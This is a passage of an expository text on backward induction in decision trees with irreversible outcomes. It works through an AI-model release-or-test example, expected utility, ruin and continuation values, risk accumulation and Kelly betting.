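# Backward induction in decision trees with irreversible outcomes

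## Decision trees and outcomes that cannot be undone

Backward induction is a method for solving a decision that comes in stages. The analyst starts with the last choice, finds the best option there, and then moves back one step, treating the later choice as settled. Repeating this back to the first choice gives a complete plan. Economists, engineers and statisticians use the method for ordinary problems such as restocking a warehouse, and it applies just as well to a developer deciding whether to release an AI model, hold it back or test it further.

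Under the standard theory of choice, if every result has a finite value, a result that can never be repaired does not by itself invalidate backward induction. Discarding options looks more dangerous in this case than when a mistake costs some money and the decision maker can try again. But the problems come from assigning the wrong value to the disaster, leaving branches unevaluated, imposing a ceiling on total risk, or having certain preferences that depart from the standard theory.

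### The parts of a tree

A decision tree is a diagram of a decision made in stages. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis for environmental policy, gives an example about a forest. The owner can clear the forest for farming now, commit to keeping it permanently, or wait. An owner who waits later learns whether the forest's ecological value is high or low, and then chooses whether to clear or keep it.

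Squares in the drawing mark decision nodes, where the decision maker picks the branch. Circles mark chance nodes, where chance determines the branch with stated probabilities. Each path through the tree ends in a final outcome, to which the decision maker assigns a value. In *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, McNamee and Celona (2008) separate factors completely under the decision maker's control, which belong at squares, from uncertain factors completely outside it, which belong at circles. The soundness of a model belongs at a circle, even if its developer feels sure of it.

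A plan is a set of choices, one for every decision node that the decision maker may reach. For example, a plan could be to wait, then clear the forest if its value turns out low and keep it if its value turns out high. Waiting is only the first move, and the plan is incomplete without a choice for each possible value.

### Where the method comes from

Several people developed backward induction in the 1940s while working on practical problems. Rust (2018), in *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?*, lists among the earliest applications Massé's 1944 work on managing hydroelectric reservoirs and Abraham Wald's 1947 work on statistical decisions in which observations are made one at a time. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, treated the statistical problem in general form. At each stage the decision maker either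 stops and acts or makes another observation, and both wrong actions and observations add to the loss. The developer's problem is nearly the same, with safety tests in place of observations.

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, named the general method "dynamic programming" in 1950. He wanted a name that was "something not even a Congressman could object to" (quoted in Dreyfus, 2002). His central idea is the principle of optimality, which he states in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954), where he calls a plan a "policy". Whatever the starting point and the first decision, the remaining decisions of a best plan must be best for the situation that the first decision produced.

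Decision trees owe their popularity to Harvard's business school. Raiffa (2002) recalls in *Decision Analysis* that he drew most problems there as trees because many of his students were bright but mathematically unsophisticated. He and his Harvard collaborator Robert Schlaifer also wrote *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which gave the field a mathematical reference work. Raiffa's standard tree had four moves: choose an experiment, see its result, choose a final act, and learn the truth. He had made little use of such trees when he taught at Columbia, because statisticians of the dominant school would not put probabilities on the second and fourth moves. They accepted the probability of a test result given an assumed truth, but not a probability for the truth itself. Raiffa and Schlaifer based that probability on expert judgement. A decision about one particular AI model also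 has to rely on judgement, because there is no long run of identical models in which to count how often a hidden flaw turns up.

### Why utility differs from money

To compare plans, the analyst needs one number for each. Expected money, the total of each sum multiplied by its probability, often does not match how people choose, for example when they buy insurance. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, trace the standard measure to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that people average the utility of money, meaning its worth to the person who has it, and that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth.

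Suppose a household with wealth of 100,000 faces a 1% chance of losing 90,000. Its expected loss is 900. With logarithmic utility, it would pay up to about 2,276 for full insurance, because each thousand matters more when fewer remain. If it compared only expected sums of money, it would pay at most 900, which is too little for an insurer to cover its costs.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea a firmer footing in 1947. They began with a person's preferences among gambles, laid down axioms that those preferences should satisfy, and showed that anyone who satisfies them ranks gambles by expected utility. This is the probability-weighted average of the values that the decision maker assigns to the final outcomes. If a plan can end in outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

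p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences. His approach is the one needed for a one-off decision.

The axioms concern single gambles and do not rely on a long run in which good and bad luck even out, which matters for a disaster that can happen only once. The utilities also have a definite meaning. If holding a model back has utility 0 and a successful release has utility 100, then assigning −200 to a failure means being indifferent between holding the model back and a gamble with a ⅔ chance of success and a ⅓ chance of that failure, since ⅔ × 100 − ⅓ × 200 = 0. The decision maker would demand better odds to risk a worse failure, so that failure would have a lower utility.

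The axioms have had critics from early on. In 1953, Maurice Allais published an example in which many people's choices violate them. Savage's own first choices did too, but after thinking it over he sided with the axioms.

Expected utility ranks plans by what the decision maker knows when choosing, so luck does not affect the ranking. McNamee and Celona conclude that a good decision must sometimes have a bad outcome. This is easy to accept about a lost bet and much harder to accept about irreparable harm, but the distinction between a decision and its result does not depend on the size of the loss.

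### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Economists use "irreversible" for rather different things. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, applies it in a single sentence to global warming, altered ecosystems and sunk investments, which do not all look alike on a decision tree.

A sunk cost is a payment that nobody can get back. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, calls most investment spending largely irreversible in this sense, because the firm cannot disinvest. The OECD chapter mentions fishing fleets, which have one use and are hard to convert to another. Paying a sunk cost need not rule out any later choice. On the tree, the cost is subtracted from every final outcome that follows the payment. Where costs simply subtract from value, this cannot change the ranking of the remaining options.

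An irreversible action removes later options, whether or not its result is bad. An owner who clears the forest now, for example, cannot preserve it next period, while an owner who waits can still clear it. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher treated a development as irreversible if it would be infinitely costly to reverse. That same year, Claude Henry called a decision irreversible if it reduces the variety of later choices for a long time. Henry's definition allows for degrees of irreversibility, which fits actual cases. According to the OECD chapter, a second forest may grow on the cleared land and look much like the first but differ from it ecologically.

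In Arrow and Fisher's definition, "infinitely" refers to the cost of going back, not to how bad it is to stay. Farmland may be impossible to turn back into the old forest and still be worth more than the forest was. In a decision tree, an infinite cost of reversal means that no branch leads back. The final outcomes keep their finite values.

An unrecoverable outcome is a final outcome whose loss no later choice can reverse. Bellman's 1954 paper, one of the founding papers of his method, includes an example. A prospector owns two gold mines and one delicate machine. Each time the machine runs, it either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold in the chosen mine and survives, or extracts nothing and ends up "damaged beyond repair". The chance of a breakdown differs between the mines. Bellman solves the problem with his ordinary method, counting a breakdown as yielding no gold then or afterwards.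 The best rule weighs the immediate expected gain at each mine against the immediate expected loss. The permanent loss needs no special treatment, though it is a modest one, because the prospector forfeits only the gold still in the ground.

Irreversible actions and unrecoverable outcomes often occur together, but neither implies the other. A developer who publishes a model in a form that anyone can copy has taken an irreversible action, but the result is good if the model is sound. A developer who can switch a model off at any time may do so only after the harm has become permanent. Caution can also lead to permanent loss. The OECD chapter discusses the argument for postponing climate policy until the science improves, and finds irreversibility on both sides, because society can neither recover what it spends on control nor undo the warming that builds up while it waits.

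### The release example

A developer has finished a model and judges that it has a 2% chance of containing a hidden flaw. The developer can release the model, hold it back, or test it first. Releasing a sound model yields 100. Releasing a flawed one yields −200 if the developer can recall and repair it, and −10,000 if the harm cannot be undone. Holding the model back yields 0.

The test costs 5. It flags 90% of flawed models but also 10% of sound ones, so a flag is evidence of a flaw, not proof. After seeing the result, the developer chooses again between releasing and holding. The test branch therefore contains Raiffa's four moves in order: the decision to test, the result, the decision to release or hold, and the discovery of whether the model was sound.

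All the figures are utilities on one scale, and the cost of the test simply subtracts from whatever follows it. The final outcomes are then these:

| Path through the tree | Value if the harm is repairable | Value if the harm is unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Release untested, model sound | 100 | 100 |
| Release untested, model flawed | −200 | −10,000 |
| Hold untested | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then release, model sound | 95 | 95 |
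| Test, then release, model flawed | −205 | −10,005 |
| Test, then hold | −5 | −5 |

The 5 is a sunk cost once the developer has incurred it, and the 10,000 is the unrecoverable outcome. Release is also an irreversible action if the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards. The table does not specify whether it can, because even a prompt withdrawal would not undo the harm counted as 10,000.

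There are six plans. Two skip the test and either release or hold the model at once. The other four begin with the test, then release only if it raises no flag, release only if it does, release either way, or hold either way. Releasing only a flagged model looks perverse, and running a test whose result changes nothing looks wasteful, but such plans belong on the list until a calculation rules them out.

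The example is simplified to keep the calculation easy. It assigns no loss to holding, whereas a real delay might lose customers or withhold a benefit from the public. The 2% is a judgement, and another expert might say 1% or 5%. The 10,000 is also a judgement, and a harder one, because nobody has lived through the outcome and compared it with a successful product launch.

Backward induction on a decision tree is also called folding back. The analyst works from the last stage to the first, averaging the values at each chance node and choosing the best option at each decision node. Pruning means discarding an option at a decision node after computing its value and finding it lower. The analyst therefore carries only a single number for each branch back to the earlier stages, without any other information about the branch, including its probability of ending in disaster.

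When the possible loss is 200, hardly anyone would object to discarding the lower-valued branch, because an unlucky developer can recall the model, repair it and carry on. It is less clear whether this is still right when the loss is 10,000, because a possible catastrophe then counts only through its contribution to an average. Some people would refuse to put a number on the catastrophe at all, because they would not risk it for a gain of 100, however small its probability. No finite utility describes that attitude. Bernoulli's function behaves the same way at total ruin, since the logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

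## How folding back finds the best plan

Folding back gives every node in a decision tree a single number, beginning with the nodes nearest the end. If V(n) is the value of node n, three rules settle all the numbers:

V(final outcome) = the utility that the decision maker assigned to it

V(chance node) = p₁V(n₁) + p₂V(n₂) + … + pₖV(nₖ)

V(decision node) = the largest of V(n₁), V(n₂), …, V(nₖ)

Here n₁ to nₖ are the nodes or outcomes at the ends of the branches, and p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities on those branches. The rules are recursive because each value depends on values one step later in the tree, until the final outcomes, whose values the analyst already has. V(n) is the continuation value of node n, the expected value of everything still to come if one acts well from there.

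On paper the procedure has five steps.

1. Write the utility of each final outcome at the end of its path.
2. Find a node whose branches all end in known values.
3. If it is a chance node, multiply each value by the probability of its branch and add the results.
4. If it is a decision node, mark the option with the highest value and strike out the rest.
5. Write the result on the node and treat the node as an end point from then on. Return to step 2 until the first node has a value.

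The marked options that remain connected to the first node make up the plan. If two options tie, either will do.

Bellman put the averaging and the choosing into one equation, since in his processes chance acts after every decision. With N stages to go in situation s,

f_N(s) = the maximum, over the available choices, of the average of f_{N−1}(z),

where z is the situation that chance produces after the choice. The alternative was to list every plan, compute the value of each and pick the highest. That is a perfectly sound method, but the list grows very fast. A process with five stages, each a choice between two options followed by a chance event with two results, has about 2.1 billion plans and only 341 decision nodes. Bellman blamed the long list on "a demand for too much information". A rule that gives the right decision in each situation is enough, and nobody has to compare complete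 sequences.

### The release example, solved twice

The tree has to follow the order in which the developer learns things. The developer sees the test result before learning whether the model is flawed, so the calculation needs the probability of a flaw given each result. The example instead gives the probability of each result given a flaw.

We can convert one into the other by counting the expected results for 10,000 models like this one. Of these, 200 are flawed, and the test flags 180 of them and passes 20. The other 9,800 are sound, and the test flags 980 and passes 8,820. The probability of a flag is therefore 11.6% (1,160 in 10,000), and 15.5% of the flagged models are flawed (180 in 1,160). Of the 8,840 models that pass, 20 are flawed, or 0.23%.

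Take the repairable case first, with a loss of 200. The last decisions are the ones after the test:

- After a flag, releasing is worth 0.845 × 95 − 0.155 × 205, or about 48.45, and holding is worth −5. The developer would release.
- After a pass, releasing is worth about 94.32 and holding −5. The developer would release here too.

Averaging the two gives 0.116 × 48.45 + 0.884 × 94.32 = 89 for the test branch. Releasing untested is worth 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 200 = 94 and holding is worth 0, so the best plan is to release at once. Testing first is worth 5 less, which is the cost of the test, because the developer would release even after a flag.

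If the loss is instead 10,000, releasing after a flag is worth about −1,472, so the developer would hold and accept −5. After a pass, releasing is still worth about 72.15. The test branch is therefore worth 0.116 × (−5) + 0.884 × 72.15 = 63.2. Releasing untested is worth 98 − 200 = −102, and holding is worth 0, so the best plan is to test and release only after a pass.

There are only six plans, so these answers are easy to check against the full list. The last column gives each plan's value for any loss L.

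| Plan | Loss of 200 | Loss of 10,000 | Loss of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 94 | −102 | 98 − 0.02L |
| Hold at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, release only after a pass | 82.8 | 63.2 | 83.2 − 0.002L |
| Test, release only after a flag | 1.2 | −175.2 | 4.8 − 0.018L |
| Test, release either way | 89 | −107 | 93 − 0.02L |
| Test, hold either way | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The highest entries, 94 and 63.2, match the results of folding back. The best plan at 10,000 still has a 0.2% probability of releasing a flawed model, which reduces its value by 20.

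### Why discarding an option is safe

Agreement in one small example proves little about larger trees. The general argument takes a few lines. Suppose a plan reaches some decision node d with probability q, the product of the probabilities on the chance branches along the way. The expected utility U of the whole plan then splits in two:

U = q × S + R

S is the expected utility of what the plan does from d onwards, and R is the contribution of every final outcome that the plan can reach without passing through d. Now replace the part of the plan that begins at d with a different sub-plan, worth S′. The change affects neither q nor R, so the new total U′ satisfies

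U′ − U = q × (S′ − S).

Replacing a sub-plan with a better one therefore raises the value of the whole plan by the improvement times the probability of reaching that sub-plan, so the replacement can never make the whole plan worse.

Any plan can be turned into the folded-back plan by going through its decision nodes from the last to the first. Wherever the plan uses an option that folding back discarded, we replace it with the option that folding back kept, together with the choices that follow that option. No replacement lowers the total, so the folded-back plan is at least as good as any other, and no discarded option can belong to a strictly better plan. A discarded option can still appear in a plan that ties with the best, but if its value was strictly lower than the kept option's, this happens only where q is zero.

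The release example illustrates the identity. When the loss is 10,000, testing and then releasing whatever the result is worth −107. Holding after a flag instead raises the value at that node by about 1,467, and the developer reaches the node with probability 0.116. The product is 170.2, which is the increase in the plan's value from −107 to 63.2.

This argument holds whether or not the damage can be repaired. An irreversible outcome is an end point with a value, like any other, and a very bad one makes S a large negative number. The ordinary recursion could therefore handle Bellman's gold-mining machine. His shortcut for that problem, which compares immediate gain with immediate loss, is less general than the recursion. He reports a counterexample to the shortcut, by Karlin and Shapiro, for more complicated processes.

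### What the proof takes for granted

The proof uses four assumptions. They are easy to overlook because ordinary business problems nearly always satisfy them.

The values have to be finite. If the developer assigns minus infinity to a flawed release, then testing and releasing only after a pass has the same value, minus infinity, as testing and releasing regardless of the result. The first plan is safer, but the difference S′ − S is undefined because it subtracts one infinity from another.

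Infinite expected values can cause the same problem even when every outcome is finite. Piunovskiy (2009), in *When Bellman's Principle Fails*, gives essentially this example. The decision maker first receives a random prize of n units, with probability proportional to 1/n², so the expected prize is infinite. They then pick a bonus of 1 or 2. Taking 1 is a mistake, yet a plan that takes it is optimal because both plans have infinite expected value. This cannot happen in a tree with finitely many branches and finite utilities.

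*On the Principle of Optimality for Nonstationary Deterministic Dynamic Programming* (Kamihigashi, 2007) shows that, in problems without chance, the best attainable values satisfy the recursion if and only if it never requires adding minus infinity to plus infinity. In the paper's example, one possible first step gives a return of minus infinity, followed by a return of 1 in every period forever. Anyone who assigns minus infinity to a catastrophe and plus infinity to an endless future after it would face the same undefined sum.

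The probabilities have to stay fixed when the plan changes. Huntley and Troffaes (2011) also assume this in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, calling it "act-state independence". In the release example, testers who know the developer will release regardless of what they find may stop looking hard, and the 90% detection rate would drop. Then q and R would both depend on the sub-plan, and the identity would no longer hold. The analyst can fix this by drawing careful and careless testing as separate branches, each with its own probabilities.

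The value of a plan has to be an average across chance branches, because only then is an improvement on one branch worth the same whatever is on the others. Sarin and Wakker (1994), in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, split this into two requirements. The evaluation at one node must not depend on the evaluation at a node on another branch, and evaluations at earlier nodes must use the numbers computed at later nodes. Sarin and Wakker show that anyone who accepts both requirements, and also allows consecutive chance nodes to be swapped, must accept the independence axiom behind expected utility.

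Some people prefer to keep two scores for each outcome, such as benefit and harm, rather than merge them into one utility. Folding back does not automatically work with two scores. D. J. White proposed a version for rewards with several components in 1982, but Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, found a case in which White's equations fail even though his assumptions hold. Mifrani also gives a sufficient condition for the equations to be valid.

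Finally, the later choices have to follow the plan. The value of 63.2 depends on the developer holding the model after a flag. If commercial pressure would lead the developer to release the model anyway, the test branch is worth −107 and the developer should hold from the start. Huntley and Troffaes note that a person keeps to a plan "only by his own resolution" and may be able to change it when he reaches a decision node.

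Under expected utility, a developer whose values have not changed has no reason to depart from the best plan partway through. If a better sub-plan existed at a node reached with positive probability, swapping it in would have improved the whole plan, so the original plan would not have been the best. This property, called time consistency, means that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best at each later point it reaches. The developer may still abandon the plan if management changes or if the team comes to see the risk as less serious as the launch date approaches. An analyst who expects such a change should draw the later release as a chance node, because the person making the first decision does not control it.

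These assumptions are sufficient, and somewhat more than pruning strictly needs. Huntley and Troffaes compare folding back with choosing from the complete list of plans, for any way of choosing, including ways that use no probabilities or utilities. The two procedures agree on every tree exactly when the way of choosing meets four conditions. Put informally, they are these:

- Options that differ only in circumstances already ruled out get the same treatment.
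- Removing rejected options does not change the verdict on the rest.
- Adding options never rescues one already rejected.
- An option rejected on one branch does not become acceptable because of a fixed result on another branch.

Expected utility meets all four, and so does pointwise dominance, a much more cautious rule that rejects an option only if some other option does better whatever the true state of the world. Pointwise dominance leaves many options unranked, but folding back with it still gives the same answer as choosing from the full list of plans.

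### A pruned tree holds for one set of values

Folding back is as valid at a loss of 10,000 as at 200, but it strikes out different branches. The formulas in the table show where the best plan changes. Releasing at once is worth 98 − 0.02L, and testing first and releasing only after a pass is worth 83.2 − 0.002L. These are equal when 0.018L = 14.8, at a loss of about 822. Holding is worth zero, and the value of testing falls to zero when 0.002L = 83.2, at a loss of 41,600. The other three plans are never best. So the developer should release at once if the loss is below about 822, test first if it is between 822 and 41,600, and hold if it is higher.

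The test's cost of 5 explains two narrow bands near these limits. At losses between about 544 and 822, a flag would change the developer's choice, but the benefit of heeding it is less than the cost of the test. At a loss of 42,000, the developer should not buy the test. But if somebody has already run it and the model has passed, releasing is better than holding, because the 5 is gone either way. That remains true up to a loss of 44,100.

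The upper limit of the middle range is about fifty times its lower limit, so two experts who put the loss at 1,000 and at 40,000 would recommend the same plan. Experts who put it at 200 and at 10,000 would recommend different plans, and a pruned tree can then cause harm.

Suppose the developer solves the tree with a loss of 200, strikes out testing and holding, and files the result. A month later the engineers conclude that nobody could undo the harm, and the developer corrects the loss to 10,000. The only branch left in the filed tree is releasing at once, which is now worth −102. The developer can always decline to release, so it does that instead, for a value of 0. The test branch is worth 63.2, but it is no longer in the tree, so the developer forgoes that amount without noticing.

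When the loss was 200, folding back also eliminated the option to hold after a flag. Even if the developer had kept the test branch at the first node, it would be worth −107 under the corrected loss without that option, and the developer would still choose to hold at the first node.

Revising a probability can change the best plan, just as revising a loss can. With the loss left at 200, testing becomes the best plan once the chance of a flaw exceeds about 7.9%. *Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown, Kelly and colleagues, 1977), written for the US Department of Defense, lists the ability to go back and change the values in an existing problem structure as an advantage of decision analysis. This works only if the structure still contains the branches that an earlier solution rejected, so the analyst should keep the full tree and fold it back again after every correction. For a tree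 of this size, a computer can do this in no noticeable time.

Testing and then releasing regardless of the result is worse by 5 than releasing at once, whether the model is sound or flawed and however large the loss. Testing and then holding regardless of the result is also worse by 5 than holding at once. Pointwise dominance therefore rules out both plans, and no correction to the loss or to the chance of a flaw could change that.

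### What the principle of optimality does and does not say

People often justify folding back by citing Bellman's principle of optimality. Under this principle, the remaining decisions of a best plan must be best for the situation that results from the first decision. This follows from the identity U′ − U = q × (S′ − S) for any situation that the plan reaches with positive probability.

The principle describes plans that are already best. Its converse is false, because a plan can have no mistakes in its later parts and still begin with the wrong option. With a loss of 10,000, for example, releasing at once leaves no later decisions to get wrong, but the plan is still worth −102. Finding the best plan therefore also requires comparing the first options with one another, as the recursion does.

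Bellman's principle of optimality, which is about plans, and the recursion are different claims, though economists often use one name for both. Kamihigashi uses the term "extended principle of optimality" for the claim that the best attainable values satisfy the recursion. The extended principle follows from Bellman's if a best plan is known to exist from every situation, which is always true in a finite tree.

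Read literally, Bellman's sentence also has a gap. Porteus (1975), in *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality*, gives a counterexample to one interpretation of it, in which a plan acts foolishly at the second stage in a state it can reach, but only with probability zero. The same thing could happen in a safety test with a continuous score, because each exact score has probability zero even though one of them must occur. If the best plan is altered at one exact score so that the developer releases a model that is almost certainly defective, the expected utility does not change, because q is zero. The altered plan is still best when judged from the start, even though its remaining decisions at that score are terrible.

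Porteus concludes that analysts of such models should rely on the optimality equations, meaning the recursion, or on the definition of optimality, rather than on the principle. He notes that the principle does hold under a weaker definition of optimality from Karl Hinderer's 1970 book. *Dynamic Programming* (Stachurski, Yang and Yang, 2024) instead uses a stricter definition, under which a plan is optimal only if it is best from every possible starting state. The altered plan does not meet that definition.

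Roughly, a plan that is best from one state is best from every state if it can get from any state to any other. Otherwise, it is still best on average across the states it reaches from its starting point, but it may or may not be best from the rest.

An experiment by Stachurski and colleagues shows that this matters outside textbooks. They trained a neural network to divide a household's wealth between spending and saving. They optimized it for a single starting wealth of 1, then compared the result with a solution for all wealth levels, computed by a method related to folding back. In one version of the problem, the household could reach any level of wealth, and the two solutions matched closely at every level.

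In another version, each unit saved returned between 0.5 and 0.8, and income lay between 1 and 8, so a household starting at 1 could never own more than 40. The network did nearly as well as possible at low wealth and much worse at levels the household never reached from its starting point. Longer training did not help, because mistakes at those levels did not reduce the quantity that training maximised.

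Folding back avoids this weakness because it picks the best option at every decision node, however unlikely the node is. But it needs probabilities for whatever comes after the node. Huntley and Troffaes therefore require nonzero probabilities at the chance nodes when they state that folding back with expected utility gives the same choices in a part of the tree as it would if that part stood alone. If a developer is certain that the model is sound and that the test never flags a sound model, calculating the chance of a flaw after a flag in the usual way means dividing zero by zero. If a flag appears anyway, the developer has to supply a new probability before using folding back to find the best option.

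## What an unrecoverable outcome costs in the tree

The loss of 10,000 in the release example was a judgement, but an analyst can calculate part of such a figure. An unrecoverable outcome takes away everything the decision maker would otherwise have gone on to do, and the value of those lost prospects is often finite.

### Ruin as a state with no way out

Suppose the developer expects to release one model after another. Each release earns r if it goes well. With probability p it ends in ruin, an unrecoverable outcome after which the developer releases no more models and earns nothing. In the tree, ruin is a state that no branch leaves, like the broken machine in Bellman's gold-mining problem.

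Let V be the continuation value for a developer who is about to make a release, and let g be the discount factor, the present worth of one unit of value that arrives one release later. Then

V = (1 − p)(r + gV).

V appears on both sides because a developer who survives one release faces the same prospects as before. Solving for it gives

V = (1 − p)r / (1 − (1 − p)g).

If r = 100, g = 0.99 and p = 0.2%, V is about 8,330. Here p is the chance of releasing a flawed model under the plan to test first and release only after a pass. If releases carried no risk, V would be 10,000.

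In the tree for a single release, we add the value of the future to each final outcome. A sound release is then worth 100 + 0.99V. Holding is worth 0.99V, because the developer can come back with the next model. Ruin is worth 0. Subtracting 0.99V from all three values doesn't change any ranking and restores the scale of the release example, with 100 for a sound release, 0 for holding and about −8,250 for ruin. Any direct damage would make the value of ruin even lower.

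A loss of 200 may accurately estimate the direct damage from a flawed release, and it is the right entry if the developer can recall the model and carry on. If the flaw also ends all later releases, the entry should include their lost value, which brings it to about 8,450. In the release example, testing first becomes better than releasing at once when the loss exceeds about 822, so an analyst who considers only one release and enters 200 would choose the wrong plan.

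We can measure the effect of an unrecoverable outcome by repeating the release example, where a flawed release loses 200 and ends the series. In the first round, releasing untested is worth 94 and testing first is worth 82.8, so the short-sighted analyst releases untested. Over the whole series, releasing untested every time is worth 94 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.99), or about 3,150, while testing every time is worth 82.8 / (1 − 0.998 × 0.99), or about 6,910. Releasing untested is therefore worth 11.2 more per round while the series lasts, but less than half as much in total.

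The price of ruin depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor g | V with no risk of ruin | V with a 0.2% risk per release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 980 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 8,330 |
| 0.999 | 100,000 | 33,290 |
| 1 (no discounting) | infinite | 49,900 |

Two analysts who agree on everything else about the model can disagree tenfold about the loss if one uses a discount factor of 0.99 and the other uses 0.999. As the last row shows, the loss is finite even without discounting if each release carries some risk, because the developer can expect only 499 successful releases before ruin. The loss becomes infinite only if the developer does not discount the future and would otherwise face no risk of ruin.

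The same equation gives the value of reducing risk. Cutting the risk from 0.2% to 0.1% on a single release is worth about 8. Cutting it to 0.1% on every release raises V from 8,330 to 9,090, a gain of 760. A better test that the developer can reuse is therefore worth roughly ninety times as much as one extra check on one model.

V includes only the developer's losses. Harm to others has to be added separately, and people disagree about how much of humanity's future to include.

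Computer scientists meet the same problem when they plan routes for robots. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) study planning problems in which some states, called dead ends, have no route to the goal. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a staged decision in which the current state contains all the relevant information about the past. One of their solutions is to assign a finite penalty D to a dead end and fold back as usual, minimising expected cost.

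Kolobov and colleagues found that a fixed penalty D for dead ends can make a state that still offers a chance of success score worse than a dead end. Suppose D is 100 and a state's only action costs 1.01, reaching the goal with probability 1% and a dead end otherwise. The state's expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01. Raising D does not help if the cost of the action rises with it. They therefore let the planner give up at any point for a cost of D, which keeps every state's cost at D or below. In their example, somebody who has forgotten to book a flight to a concert in another city can write off the ticket instead of hiring a jet. This is sensible for a concert, where giving up is a real option with a known cost, but makes less sense for a fatal accident, because nobody can choose to accept the penalty for one in advance and so avoid the remaining costs.

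### How small risks accumulate

A 0.2% risk of ruin may be negligible for one release, but it grows over repeated releases. If each release has a probability p of ruin, the probability of at least one ruin in n releases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.2% per release, this is 9.5% after 50 releases and exceeds 50% after 347. A developer who skips the test runs a 2% risk each time, or 63.6% over 50 releases.

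Someone who approves each release separately never sees the accumulated risk of 9.5%. Folding back over the whole series accounts for it, because the factor (1 − p) multiplies everything that comes later. A decision about a single release can also account for it if the loss entered for ruin includes the continuation value. A ceiling on total risk is another way to handle accumulation, but it affects folding back quite differently.

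Some decision makers care only about avoiding irreversible harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models this goal, defining catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a crashed robotic vehicle or a serious medical error. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The aim is to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The rounds do not have to be independent, because each probability is conditional on having avoided catastrophe so far.

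A product looks like a poor fit for a method built on sums and averages, but folding back handles it if the probabilities are known. Write S_N(s) for the best chance of surviving N more rounds from situation s. Then

S_N(s) = the maximum, over the available choices, of (the chance of surviving this round) × (the average of S_{N−1}(z)),

where z is the situation that follows if the decision maker survives. Improving a later chance of survival can never reduce the product, because the number that multiplies it is never negative. We can also see this without a new recursion. Give survival to the end a utility of 1 and ruin a utility of 0, and expected utility is the probability of survival, so the earlier proof applies unchanged.

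Suppose a developer can either patch a system or rebuild it. Patching gives a 99.9% chance of surviving this round but only a 95% chance of surviving the next, while rebuilding gives 99% in each. The chance of surviving both rounds is therefore 94.9% with the patch and 98.0% with the rebuild. A developer who folds back the tree would rebuild, but one who chose the safest option one round at a time would patch.

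Plaut and colleagues also distinguish total risk from average risk, which much of learning theory does not. A common standard for a learning algorithm is that its average shortfall per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. A risk of catastrophe of 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on would meet that standard, because the average risk per round keeps falling toward zero. Over 999 rounds the average is only 0.65%, but the chance of surviving all of them is one in a thousand.

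Their paper is about an agent that does not know these probabilities and cannot learn them by trial and error, since one trial may be the last. The agent can ask a mentor what to do. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm that asks ever more rarely is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by ordinary standards, an algorithm can avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while the rate of asking falls towards zero. Folding back avoids this difficulty only because the analyst has already written the probabilities on the tree.

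Survival alone is a strange aim for the developer, because holding every model forever in the release example gives a survival probability of 1 but earns nothing. The utilities must value something besides survival for the developer to have a reason to release.

### The gambler who stakes everything

Folding back produces its worst-looking result under the opposite aim, maximizing expected money. Suppose a gambler can play many rounds and bet any part of their money in each, with a 60% chance of winning the amount staked and a 40% chance of losing it.

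At the last bet, staking the whole fortune w gives an expected 0.6 × 2w = 1.2w, and staking nothing leaves w. Any other stake gives an expected value between these, so the gambler stakes everything. Reaching the last bet with w is therefore worth 1.2w. Because this value is proportional to w, the same reasoning applies one bet earlier, and folding back through the whole tree leads the gambler to stake everything every time.

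After 20 bets the expected fortune is about 38 times the starting sum. The bettor has about one chance in 27,000 of having more than a million times that sum, and otherwise has nothing. As the number of bets grows, the expected fortune keeps rising even though ruin becomes practically certain.

Each step of the backward induction that led the gambler here is correct. No other plan has a higher expected fortune, so listing all the plans and comparing their expected money would lead to the same recommendation. The fault is in the goal of maximizing expected money, which counts the millionth unit of money as worth exactly as much as the first.

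Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked through this problem for a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire. He noted that a high expected fortune "would be little comfort" to somebody who would go broke with probability one if the game went on indefinitely. His gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of current wealth each time. Winning multiplies wealth by 1 + f and losing multiplies it by 1 − f, so with a 60% chance of winning the long-run growth rate per bet is

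0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f).

The long-run growth rate of wealth is highest at f = 0.2, at about 2% per bet. Kelly showed that in an endless game, a gambler who stakes this fraction will, with probability one, "eventually get ahead and stay ahead" of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction.

Staking too much is dangerous even when the gambler always keeps something back. *Optimal Gambling Systems*, a paper on games that favour the player, describes a critical fraction of wealth to stake on each bet. With probability one, wealth grows without limit if the gambler stakes less than this fraction and shrinks towards zero if the gambler stakes more. For this bet the critical fraction is about 39%. If the gambler stakes half each time, the expected fortune rises by 10% per bet, but the actual fortune shrinks by about 3% per bet over a long run.

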